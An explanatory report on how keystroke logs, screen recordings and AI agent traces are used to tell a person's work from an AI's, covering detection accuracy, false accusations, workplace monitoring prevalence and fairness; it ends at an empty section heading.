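# Recording how people work with AI: what it proves, what it exposes and how it changes behaviour

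## What is recorded when people work with AI, and why?

Process telemetry means automatic records of how people make a piece of work. It includes logs of a writer's keystrokes, videos of a programmer's screen and the files in which an AI tool stores what it did. Employers have long kept such records to see whether staff turn up and how fast they work. AI assistants have given the records another use, attribution, which means assigning parts of a finished work to a person, an AI or both.

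Suppose an analyst uses an AI assistant, as her firm allows, to write a 500-word report for a client and the code behind its figures. The report reads well and the code runs. Her employer now wants to know what she did and what the assistant did, perhaps to decide her bonus or because the client has asked.

### Why the finished work no longer shows who made it

Reading the report carefully will not help the employer much. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which readers could tell AI text from human text about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Readers tend to take muddled organisation and bad grammar as signs of a human author, and anyone can ask a model to add them.

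Some schools have tried software that looks for AI writing in students' text and ended up in disputes with students and parents over false accusations. An important measure of such software is its false positive rate, the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can put many honest people under suspicion. Suppose a firm forbids AI for certain reports and tests 220 of them, of which 200 are honest and 20 are not. If the test has a false positive rate of 5% and catches 16 of the 20 dishonest reports, it will also flag 10 honest ones, so 10 of the 26 flagged reports will be honest. If there were still 200 honest reports but only five dishonest ones, and the test caught four of those, 10 of the 14 flagged reports would be honest.

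The analyst's case is even harder, because her report probably went back and forth between her and the assistant. Mehta and colleagues point out that most research on detection covers text written entirely by an AI and neglects text that an AI drafted and a person then reworked.

Programmers keep a full history of their files with version-control systems such as Git, whose "git blame" command lists who last changed each line. According to *Agent Trace* (2026), a note from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, such tools record that a line changed but not whether a person, an AI or both changed it. If the analyst saves the assistant's code under her own name, the history will list the change as hers.

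In 2024 and 2025, 30% of workers in the European Union used AI in their jobs, most often for writing, according to *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. This has led to interest in recording how a text is written. Mehta and colleagues propose that students prove authorship by handing in a record of their typing with the essay, reasoning that a writer's pauses and revisions are harder to fake than a style.

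### Keystroke logs, session recordings and agent traces

A keystroke log is a time-stamped list of the keys a person pressed while working. A small program in the web page where she types can collect one. The program records when each key goes down and when it comes up, from which one can calculate how long she held each key and how long she waited before pressing the next. Because the log includes Backspace and Delete, it also preserves sentences she wrote and then deleted.

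The log records typing in great detail but almost nothing else. If the analyst pastes in 500 words, the log will contain a paste command at most. Mehta and colleagues therefore disabled copy and paste for their student volunteers, and they assume that any school using their method will also block auto-completion and file uploads, restrictions that few offices could work under.

Employers can also collect much cruder data, such as keystrokes per minute, which Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) lists among the things they now observe. This count leaves out pauses and deletions, so it is very weak evidence of who composed a text.

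A session recording is a set of screenshots, a video or a replayable edit history of someone's work on a computer. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), includes screenshots, webcam footage, audio recordings, keystroke tracking and specialist software that follows workers' activity in its definition of monitoring. Some recordings capture much more than others. An edit history, like those kept by online word processors, covers one document, and an employer replaying it could see 500 words appear at once. Screen video would also show the chat window the words came from and anything else the worker had open.

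An agent trace is a log of what people asked an AI agent to do, what it did and which parts of the output it produced. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as editing a set of files, largely by itself.) The AI tool creates the log, so no program needs to watch the person's screen or keyboard, though the log does include their instructions. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), for example, is a draft format from the maker of an AI code editor. Each record lists files and the ranges of lines in each file that came from a particular conversation with an AI. It can also include the model's name, a link to the conversation and a digital fingerprint of the lines, which lets software recognise them after someone has moved them. The format has four labels for the source of a range: human, AI, mixed and unknown.

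Much of what a record can hold is optional. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record contains an identifier, a time, a file name and a note that AI produced lines 1 to 50, but not the model or the conversation. A fuller record can hold the whole exchange. The draft standard *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) has one part for what code was produced and by whom, and another for how it was produced, stored as a replayable sequence of messages, tool calls, reasoning and events. Existing tools tend to focus on one or the other. The open-source program *agentdiff* works with Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and several other coding agents, and stores the agent, the model, an excerpt of the prompt and the exact lines. LangChain's *Coding agent metadata contract* specifies the metadata that agents must attach to the runs they send to LangSmith, the company's logging service,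 so that developers can search and filter whole sessions.

All of these formats come from software development. They would cover the analyst's scripts but miss her report, unless she wrote it in a code repository. For the report, the employer would have to rely on her chat history with the assistant.

### What people want the records for

People who collect these records have at least five purposes, and data that suit one of them often suit another badly.

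Schools mostly want to check honesty. To tell whether a piece of work followed a rule, such as a ban on AI, they need a record of how the whole text was written, and perhaps a sample of the student's ordinary typing for comparison. They don't need a record of what else the student does on the computer. The analyst broke no rule by using AI, so honesty only matters in her case if she has told the client that some part is her own unaided work.

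Giving credit requires a record of whether the person or the model produced each part of the work, such as a paragraph or a function. It also requires some evidence of where the ideas came from, which in practice means the person's prompts and their reactions to the model's answers, but not their typing speed.

Employers have long recorded work to judge performance. Using technology to observe, record and analyse employees' work is called electronic performance monitoring, and it gives managers numbers they can compare across people and months. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, a pharmacist describes an employer that tracked the length of her calls and appointments, then asked in her evaluations why she took so long with each patient.

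Such numbers are useful only if they vary with what the employer cares about. Correlation, written r, measures how closely two things vary together on a scale from -1 to 1. If the quality of reports rose in a perfectly straight line with the number of keystrokes, r would be 1. If it fell in a perfectly straight line, r would be -1, and if there were no linear relation, r would be 0. Values in between are easy to overrate, because the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for is r squared. With an r of 0.3, keystrokes would account for 9% of the variation in quality between reports. Even a high r would not show that more typing makes a report better, since a difficult client might lead to both more typing and a better report.

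Audits of AI agents focus on the agent rather than the analyst. If her code counts one quarter's sales twice, the firm will want to know which model wrote the faulty lines, what instructions it was given, and what else it changed. That requires a detailed trace of the agent's work, but not a log of the analyst's keystrokes. Ideally, nobody should be able to alter the trace undetected, so *agentdiff* adds a cryptographic signature to each record.

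Developers who want training data for AI need many examples of ordinary computer use and care little whose they are. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta gave this reason for logging its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks. Protests and an internal leak then led Meta to suspend the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

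An employer that has recordings made for one purpose will be tempted to use them for another, which is called secondary use. The usual objection is privacy, but the data may also be unsuited to the new purpose. For example, a firm cannot use a log of typing speeds kept for performance reviews to work out which paragraphs an analyst wrote.

### Three questions that people run together

"Who did what?" sounds like one question. In the analyst's case it is at least three:

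1. Was a person at the keyboard?
2. Did the words originate with that person?
3. How much did the person contribute?

Typing a text and composing it can be entirely separate. Suppose the analyst asks the assistant for a report, puts it on her second monitor and types it out word for word. This is transcription, typing out text that already exists. She typed every letter, but none of the words originated with her. If she instead dictates the whole report to a colleague, the words are hers even though the colleague does all the typing.

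A third version of her afternoon is probably the most common in an office that allows AI. She decides which comparison the client needs, rejects two of the assistant's drafts because they answer the wrong question, notices the double-counted sales, has the assistant correct the code, and pastes in the third draft unchanged. Although she typed perhaps a hundred words of instructions and wrote none of the report, she did most of what the client is paying for. Contribution, meaning what a person or AI added to a work, includes ideas, choices and checking as well as words or lines. A measure that counted only words or lines would put her contribution close to zero.

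Keystroke logs are the most direct evidence of whether someone was typing. They may also help to establish who it was. Mehta and colleagues cite research that could pick out one typist among 1,000 from 100 keystrokes. In their own study, they tried to identify where the words came from by looking for differences in rhythm between composing, transcribing and paraphrasing. Their method worked better than detectors that look only at the text, but less well against deliberate disguise. The participants were mostly students, and paraphrasing can mean something different in other settings. A student who rewords an AI's answer in an exam is cheating, while an analyst who does the same may simply be editing, and the typing might look identical.

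Agent traces record the origin of lines of code but do not measure how much the person contributed. Cursor's specification expressly excludes legal ownership and any assessment of the quality of the AI's work. The label "mixed" covers both human-edited AI output and AI-edited human code, so a developer who corrected one variable name and one who rewrote nine lines in ten could get the same label. Someone still has to read the conversation to judge the value of the developer's decisions.

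### How common monitoring is

Published figures on workplace monitoring range from about one worker in ten to nine firms in ten. They can all be right because the surveys count different things.

The most detailed European numbers come from AIM-WORK, a Joint Research Centre survey conducted in 2024 and 2025 across all EU member states. It had 70,316 respondents, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez et al., 2025) reports the results. Eurofound's *A new world of work* uses a separate 2024 survey of European workers. For the United States, *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) uses a YouGov sample of 1,273 workers. Two other surveys asked managers what their firms use. The OECD surveyed more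 than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, and the Chartered Management Institute polled over 900 British managers, as reported in Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025).

| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers who say their employer monitors keystrokes, screen or document use | 11% |
| Eurofound | European workers who say a computer program monitors their performance to some or a large extent | 17% |
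| Hertel-Fernandez | US workers who report any electronic monitoring, cameras and location tracking included | 68.5% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | US workers who report productivity monitoring | 36.8% |
| OECD | Managers whose firms have at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | US 90%, four European countries 79%, Japan 40% |
| Management-Issues | UK managers whose organisation monitors on-site staff | 36% |

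The OECD's figure is as high as 90% because its definition is wide enough to include electronic timesheets and software that draws up the weekly rota. At the other end, the 11% in AIM-WORK is closest to the analyst's situation because it measures the recording of what people do on their computers.

The table leaves out the comparable American figure. Among workers who regularly use computers, phones or tablets for work, 52.1% told Hertel-Fernandez that their employer monitors that use, which is about 43% of all workers. His question was broader than the European one, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. AIM-WORK also asked about internet use (14%) and about calls and e-mails (12%), and even if no worker reported more than one of these, the three figures would total only 37%. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that legal restrictions may hold the numbers down in countries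 such as Germany and Greece.

Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that workers' reports can be wrong, because some will not know about monitoring software on their machines and others will imagine software that is not there. In AIM-WORK, only about half said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring practices.

Screen recording, the most revealing of the common methods, looks fairly rare in ordinary employment. The British poll puts it at 14%, against 39% for log-in and log-off times. These percentages presumably refer only to organisations that monitor, since 39% is more than the share of managers who reported monitoring on-site staff at all. If so, roughly one in twenty organisations use screen recording. Screen surveillance seems more common in online platform work, where freelancers do professional jobs remotely through a website. According to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic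 control shapes platform work* (2026), half of the workers in a European survey reported it.

The lists of practices in the OECD and AIM-WORK surveys don't include telling a person's work from an AI's. The figures therefore show how many employers already have the equipment, but not how many use it for that purpose.

The claim that over 73% of American companies monitor their staff online comes from ExpressVPN's *U.S. survey*, a poll of 1,500 employers by a company that sells privacy software.

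## Can typing records show whether a person composed a text?

Researchers can use typing records to tell pasted text from typed text almost every time, but they have much more trouble telling whether a typist is composing or copying. The highest accuracy figures come from experiments in which the copyists had no reason to hide what they were doing. The studies have mostly involved students, exam candidates and paid online volunteers rather than office workers.

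### From key presses to a verdict

A keystroke detector starts from a list of key events. *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* (Thibault and Sorokin, 2024) gives an example in a format from Cursive Technology, where Thibault works. When someone presses the letter v, the program saves the letter, the label "keyDown", the time in milliseconds and ID numbers for the person and the course.

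The detector uses these times to calculate intervals, chiefly how long each key is held and the gaps between keys. It may not need a record of which letters were typed. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for Duolingo's online English exam that replaces each key with one of four categories: input, deletion, cursor movement or other. Mehta and colleagues also use the text, including the number of spelling mistakes and of nouns per sentence.

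Most detectors then boil the intervals down to a few dozen features. The common ones are:

- Pauses. Gaps under 200 milliseconds mostly come from the movement of the fingers, while a gap of two seconds or more usually means that the writer is planning or rereading.
- Bursts, which are stretches of typing between two long pauses or between two revisions.
- Deletions.
- Insertions, which are additions to an earlier part of the text rather than to the end of it.

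Deletions also lower the ratio of the finished text's length to the number of characters typed. If the analyst types 4,000 characters and her report has 3,000, the ratio is 0.75. Someone who retypes the same report with few mistakes will have a ratio close to 1.

Another feature is how much the intervals vary, which one can measure by dividing their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) by their mean. For intervals of 100, 120, 400, 110 and 120 milliseconds, the mean is 170 and the standard deviation about 115, so the measure is about 0.68. For intervals of 100, 105, 95, 110 and 90 milliseconds, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation about 7, so the measure is about 0.07. Nearly all of the difference comes from the one long gap in the first series, which could mean that the writer stopped to choose a word or that something interrupted her.

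The last step is a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled "composed" or "copied". One popular type, the random forest, consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts the texts with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average pause exceeded one second, and the majority result becomes the forest's classification. The classifier produces a score, and the people running the detector choose the cut-off above which they will treat a text as copied. If they lower the cut-off, they will catch more copyists but also accuse more honest writers.

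### Why pasted text is easy to spot

If the analyst pastes in 3,000 characters, they are recorded as a single event. Typing almost never produces an event that large. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, examined 5.1 million keystrokes that 487 programming students typed in 2019, before capable chatbots existed. The median burst was six characters long, and only 0.2% of the students' logs contained an insertion of more than 100 characters.

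Davalos and Zhang then took 1,447 real sessions in which paid writers had composed stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. Since nobody has published logs of people pasting in a whole AI essay and tidying it up, they simulated 400 such sessions. A crude rule that flagged any session with a burst of more than 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real ones. A classifier with eight features wrongly flagged one real session. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that these results are partly circular, because the simulated sessions contained huge pastes by design. Still, it is hard to see how a real 3,000-character paste could look like typing.

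Counting keystrokes also works on real people. Asher and colleagues, in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), logged the typing of 928 people who were answering paid surveys. They flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked each flagged case by hand. About 9% had submitted answers they could not have typed. Text that a program enters without a person at the keyboard is also fairly easy to recognise if its timing is as even as in the second series above.

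But a paste doesn't show where the words came from. The analyst may have written the report in another program, dictated it, worked on it offline or pasted in a template from her employer. Davalos and Zhang list these as innocent explanations and argue that a flag can be a reason to talk to the writer but can't support a finding of misconduct.

The method also fails when people accept a sentence from AI here and there, which is how they most often work with it. The classifier often confused sessions with plenty of AI help and sessions with little or none, even though the writers had kept 93% of the characters that the AI inserted. Of the code suggestions that programmers accepted in a separate set of recordings, only 14% stayed fully intact, perhaps because code that doesn't work has to be fixed. Davalos and Zhang are pleased that ordinary AI help goes unnoticed, since students who use AI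 as their teachers permit shouldn't come under suspicion. But it makes the method useless to an employer who wants to divide the credit for a report between the writer and the AI.

### Why composing and copying are hard to tell apart

When an analyst retypes an AI assistant's report from her second monitor, she uses the same keyboard and types with the same ordinary rhythm as when she writes her own. A detector can therefore distinguish the two only by signs of thinking. People who are composing tend to pause before sentences and go back to change what they wrote, while people who are copying tend to pause in the middle of words, probably because they have to look up at the source.

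Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, a paper for the Educational Data Mining conference. Before ChatGPT was released, they paid American adults on a crowd-work site to write argumentative essays in 30 minutes. They chose 500 good essays from the 4,992 they collected, then paid other workers to type them out word for word. The table gives the average for each group.

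| Measure | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Average pause, counting gaps over 200 milliseconds | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Length of the final text divided by everything typed | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Pauses within words | 409 | 765 |

The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on 70% of the essays and tested them on the other 300. The best, a random forest, classified 297 correctly (99%). The other three got 96% to 98% right. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work, and the paper mentions no commercial funding.

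The averages for composers and copyists are far apart, but individuals overlap. Composers' average pauses had a standard deviation of 0.78 seconds, so a composer one standard deviation below the mean paused for about 0.87 seconds, close to the typical copyist's pause. The number of inserted characters varied even more, with a standard deviation larger than the mean, so plenty of honest writers must have inserted very little.

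The experiment's conditions also made detection easier. The copyists were told to reproduce the text exactly, and the researchers discarded logs in which they did something else. One group composed and another copied, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the groups. That probably isn't the main explanation, since an earlier study by Trezise and colleagues, which the paper summarises, had the same 62 people compose and copy and found a similar pattern. But Conijn and colleagues, who compared short e-mails with copies of a single fable, reached only 78% accuracy. All of these tasks are very different from an analyst writing a report over two days, between meetings and with her sources open.

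The paper's text reports that two honest essays were misjudged as copied, though its table shows only one. According to the text, both writers had made almost no insertions or deletions. Crossley and colleagues suggest that the two may have used an early AI model after all, or that they planned carefully and then wrote fluently. The keystroke log couldn't show which explanation was right, in the very cases where it would be most needed, and the researchers had no other evidence.

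Few cheats will copy word for word if they know someone is logging their typing, so Mehta and colleagues added rewording to their tests. In their original data, 40 students answered questions unaided and later typed out ChatGPT's answers. In the newer data, 90 people, mostly students on a Delhi course about language models, first wrote two answers from their own knowledge. They then wrote answers with a chatbot's help and were told to put its text into their own words. The unaided session always came first, so practice may account for some of the difference between the two.

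Mehta and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were assisted) and recall (the share of assisted texts that were flagged). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. Their best detector reached an F1 of 91% on the copied answers, with error rates of 4% and 12%. On the reworded answers it fell to 76%, with error rates of 16% and 26%. A neural network did better on the reworded answers, at 87%, with both error rates at about 17%.

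In each pair, one number is the rate of missed cheating and the other is the false positive rate, but the paper's definitions and some of its results label them in opposite ways. Whichever labelling is right, the detectors wrongly flagged at least one in 25 honest answers when distinguishing them from copied ones, and about one in six or more when distinguishing them from reworded ones.

The paper also reports an F1 of around 97% for people whose typing the detector had never seen, but that figure comes from pooling these data with two older collections that contain no AI text. In one, people retyped a speech by Steve Jobs, and in the other they retyped their own earlier writing. When Mehta and colleagues trained a detector on the two older collections and tested it on the students, F1 was 72%, but one error rate was 95% and the other 1% because the detector had put nearly every text in the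 same class. If half of a set of texts are copied, flagging every one gives an F1 of 67%. A firm that bought a detector trained on other writers could have the same problem.

One author works for Adobe, which sells document software. Another, Rajesh Kumar of Bucknell University, restricts copying and pasting in his own courses. In *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty* (Ferlazzo, 2026), Kumar says that keystroke detection isn't ready to be the only basis for judging misconduct and needs testing outside the laboratory.

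In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) looks for signs of thinking in the pauses before words. People who are composing should slow down before difficult passages, which they are still working out, while copying speed should depend mainly on finger movement. Condrey scores each word for difficulty, for example by how unexpected it is after the previous two words, and correlates the score with the pause before the word. The Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of raw values so that one very long pause can't dominate the result, is 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

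This is a better idea than counting pauses, because a slow typist and a fast one can get the same correlation. But the figures for composing and copying come from different datasets, and Condrey says the same people still need to be recorded doing both. His full detector, which he tested on 4,971 writers, had an AUC of 0.83. This means that, given a random pair of texts, one it should accept and one it should reject, it ranked them in the wrong order about one time in six, compared with half the time for a coin toss. The texts it had to reject ranged from plain pastes to deliberate disguise. Condrey is affiliated with a company, Writerslogic, and proposes building the check into ordinary writing software. His design rounds every interval to a multiple of five milliseconds, because precise timings can also identify a typist and may show signs of illness.

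Keystroke timing alone can show that a person typed a text but not where the text came from, as Condrey concluded in an earlier paper, *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026).

The most realistic test comes from Duolingo, whose English exam people take at home under video surveillance. Candidates have five minutes for a writing task and cannot paste. Niu and colleagues collected 12,000 answers from candidates whom human proctors had caught using outside help, and 126,000 from candidates with clean records. Their detector had an AUC of 0.95. Because an exam company must avoid accusing many innocent customers, they also set the cut-off at a false positive rate of 1%, and the detector then caught 41% of the candidates who had used outside help. Simpler detectors that used only summary features, ignoring the order of the keystrokes, caught 11% to 13%.

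Even the 41% may make the method look better than it is. A case counted as copying only if the proctors had video evidence and a separate AI-text detector agreed, so the 12,000 leave out candidates who copied without looking suspicious. All the authors work for Duolingo.

### How many of the accused would be innocent

Suppose an organisation forbids people to copy out AI text and receives 1,000 reports, of which 200 are copied. It has a test that catches 90% of copied reports and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The test will flag 180 copied reports and 80 honest ones, so 31% of accusations based on it will be false. It will miss the other 20 copied reports.

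A better test would help, and so would knowing how many people copy, but organisations rarely have that figure. The 9% that Asher and colleagues found is one estimate. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study, funded by the survey company Prolific, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies appeared to contain AI text. Among 400 responses from a thirteenth company, the figure was about 16%. Neither study measured copying by hand, and survey-takers aren't employees, but the estimates vary widely. The table shows how this variation affects the results of the 90% test and of a test with the error rates of Duolingo's detector.

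| Copied reports out of 1,000 | Test | Copyists flagged | Honest writers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 90 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 81 | 91 | 53% |
| 10 | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 200 | Catches 41%, wrongly flags 1% | 82 | 8 | 9% |
| 90 | Catches 41%, wrongly flags 1% | 37 | 9 | 20% |
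| 10 | Catches 41%, wrongly flags 1% | 4 | 10 | 71% |

The cautious test wrongly flags far fewer people, but it misses most of those who copied. When copying is rare, even this test is wrong about most of the people it flags. This problem is especially serious for employers, because few of their staff will have any reason to retype AI text by hand if they are allowed to paste it.

### People whose typing is unusual

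These error rates are averages, and the errors will affect some people far more than others. Dictated text appears in blocks without keystrokes, much like pasted text. People with motor impairments may leave long, irregular gaps that have nothing to do with planning. Blind writers often pause to listen to a screen reader, and slow typists may seem to be thinking when they are looking for a key. Condrey lists all these groups and acknowledges that he has no data on them.

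The errors can also favour the person. Someone writing in a second language may hesitate over difficult words even while copying, and Condrey expects this could make copied text look composed. An honest colleague who writes fluently and rarely revises could still be wrongly suspected of copying.

His remedy is to compare people with their own past typing instead of a general norm, and to offer alternatives, such as questioning them about the text, where typing records can't work. Questioning seems more promising, because people's typing changes from one task to the next. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, a study of students' writing portfolios, cites earlier research by Deane and Zhang showing that only a limited subset of keystroke features stayed even moderately stable when the same people wrote on different essay questions. An employer who has recorded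 an analyst typing her monthly sales summary may learn little from it about how she writes an apology to a client.

Jiang and colleagues published a study of fairness in this kind of detection in 2024, using large-scale writing assessments. According to Condrey, the differences between demographic groups were negligible, apart from a small one between men and women in how often the detectors misjudged them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether the detectors are fair to people who dictate or who have a disability. Three of the five researchers, Paul Deane, Jiangang Hao and Mo Zhang, also have a commercial connection, as they are among the inventors on a patent that the American testing organisation ETS lists for catching essay fraud from keystrokes, *Behavior-based Electronic Essay Assessment Fraud Detection* (Deane, Choi and colleagues, 2023).

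Niu and colleagues also checked whether their detector was fair to candidates from different regions. At the 1% setting, it correctly cleared 99.8% of honest candidates from Northern America, 98.5% from Southern Asia and 97.2% from Eastern Asia. They describe these differences as small, but the detector flagged about two in 1,000 honest candidates from Northern America and 28 in 1,000 from Eastern Asia. Some of those 28 may in fact have copied, since the researchers could exclude from the honest group only the candidates they had reason to doubt.

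Duolingo doesn't act on an alert until a proctor has watched the recording and looked for other evidence. In principle, this should remove most of the mistakes. To test this, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake copying alerts to exams that had already passed every check and mixed them into the proctors' normal work. In the first round, the proctors rejected only half of the fake alerts. Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines, which had listed "irregular typing patterns" as a suspicious sign, and told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they could see something suspicious in the video. In the second round, they rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

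The proctors also treated nationalities differently. In the first round they rejected 68% of the fake alerts against American, Canadian and French candidates, 40% of those against Indians and only 18% of those against Chinese. After the new guidelines, these figures rose to 87%, 58% and 71%. The groups were small, between 15 and 30 people each, and the two rounds used different exams, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, in the first round proctors were least likely to reject fake alerts against Chinese candidates, and China is one of the countries where the detector seems most prone to false alarms. Under the stricter rules, proctors also rejected more of the genuine alerts, 13% instead of 9%, and Belzak and colleagues could not tell how many of those candidates had really been copying.

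## What do screen recordings and replays add?

Session recordings can often show where text came from, which keystroke timing leaves out, because they record more than typing. The most useful recordings as evidence usually also capture the most about the person.

### From version history to video

*Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories to Guard Against AI* (Young, 2024) describes teachers asking to see the version history of students' documents, in systems such as Google Docs, to check for signs of AI writing. Suppose the analyst uses the assistant for only one paragraph of her report this time, 90 words on why sales fell in the north. The version history might show no paragraph at 2:10 and a complete one at 2:20. A reader couldn't tell from those two versions whether she typed, dictated or pasted it.

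A writing replay shows what happened in those ten minutes. In ASCD's *Grading Writing Just Got Weird*, a teacher explains that the browser extension Draftback turns a document's revision history into a video. Another extension, which its makers present in Revision History's *Built for teachers*, also lists the passages a student pasted and the time spent writing. These replays hold roughly the same information as a full keystroke log, but a manager can follow them without training in statistics.

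In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the makers' public documentation to compare eight such products, including their own. All eight offered replay and seven recorded copying and pasting, but only three logged help from an AI assistant. One of the three, Grammarly Authorship, labels each word as typed by a person, copied from an AI tool or taken from another source, according to Grammarly. Labels like these could show the employer that the 90 words came from a chatbot.

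Paste markers can flag legitimate pastes and miss AI text that was never pasted. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) mentions an earlier tool that flagged nearly every student's file because the programming assignments began with pasted starter code. For *Editrail*, Zhang, Jhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 programmers, most of them students, working with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that answers questions and completes code as people type. Direct pastes made up only 1.3% of the edits, though a single paste can be large, and accepted completions made up 14.9%. Their replay tool therefore marks both, along with typed code that closely resembles the assistant's output.

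Some tools also record when the writer leaves the document. Humanly, the writing platform that Zhu and colleagues built, would log that the analyst left at 2:12 and returned at 2:15, but not which website, program or device she used in between. Byline, from the makers of the Revision History extension, logs website visits, browser-extension activity and AI use as well, according to Revision History (2026).

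Periodic screenshots capture whatever is on the screen, including the text in a chat window, but they miss most of what happens. If the software takes one every ten minutes, a two-minute visit to a chatbot has a one in five chance of appearing. Even with six such visits at unrelated times, there is about a one in four chance that none of them appears. A day of screenshots without a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the analyst didn't use one. A single screenshot of a chat window also doesn't show what she did with the answer.

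Continuous screen video closes most of these gaps. It would show the analyst's prompt, the answer, how long she kept it open, and what she pasted and rewrote, but not anything she did on her phone.

### Turning a recording into a judgement

Anyone judging a long recording must first divide it into segments and label each one. Conijn et al. point out in *Automated procedure to identify and visualize phases in writing* that researchers often segment writing logs rather arbitrarily, for example into three equal parts, or have to label them extensively by hand.

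Software can label sentences by who wrote them if the log includes the AI's suggestions. Shibani, Rajalakshmi and colleagues did this in *Visual representation of co-authorship with GPT-3*, using 1,445 sessions, apparently from the same collection that Davalos and Zhang used. Their program rebuilds the text at every keystroke, groups the events by sentence and labels each sentence as the writer's, GPT-3's or a mixture. The average text had 29 sentences. About four came from the researchers' opening prompt, 16 from the writer alone, fewer than one from GPT-3 alone and nearly eight from the two together. Almost all of GPT-3's contribution was therefore in sentences labelled "mixed", and that label doesn't show how much of a sentence came from each.

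Ordinary screen video doesn't include a list of events, so someone has to watch it. The most thorough example is a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly all tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. The tools date from early 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of today's AI.

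The developers usually recorded their screens. Labellers watched 128 of the recordings, 143 hours in all, and marked what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. They chose from 27 categories, such as writing code, reading documentation, writing a prompt and waiting for the AI. When a developer switched back and forth between reading and writing code, the labellers counted the whole stretch as writing if writing took up more than half the time.

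When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. The video also let reviewers check whether developers followed the experiment's rules. They found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, at least one of them apparently accidental. Developers did not use AI in about one in six of the recorded tasks that allowed it.

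These labels describe people's activity, not their contribution to the work. The labellers had separate categories for a developer who seemed to be thinking and one who seemed to have stepped away from the computer, although in both cases nothing on the screen moves. If the analyst spent ten minutes working out which comparison her client needed, a labeller might well label her as absent.

### What the recording cost

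Labelling took so long that Becker and colleagues covered only 29% of the hours the developers worked. They started with the shorter recordings, which may have biased the results. They then dropped recordings that were broken, showed cheating or differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. This left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours, about six in ten of the labelled hours.

The instructions to labellers give a default playback rate of 5, which presumably means five times normal speed. At that speed, 143 hours of video would take almost 29 hours to play, before any pausing, rewinding or labelling. Reviewing ten hours of the analyst's screen for one report would take at least two hours. METR also wanted labellers who could program and had used the AI code editor in question. It checked a tenth of their submissions against its own labels and offered a $250 bonus for accuracy.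 This check is sensible, but it doesn't measure how often two labellers would agree.

The video was almost unnecessary for measuring time. On tasks with both recordings and developers' own time reports, the slowdown was 24% according to the reports and 25% according to the length of the recordings.

Even time has since become harder to measure. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones, and neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

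Some developers also found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Hours would be hard to measure from video for the same reason. If the analyst has three agents running while she reads a fourth document, her "time spent in an AI tool" could be counted as anything from zero to three times the length of her afternoon.

### How accurate are the reviewers?

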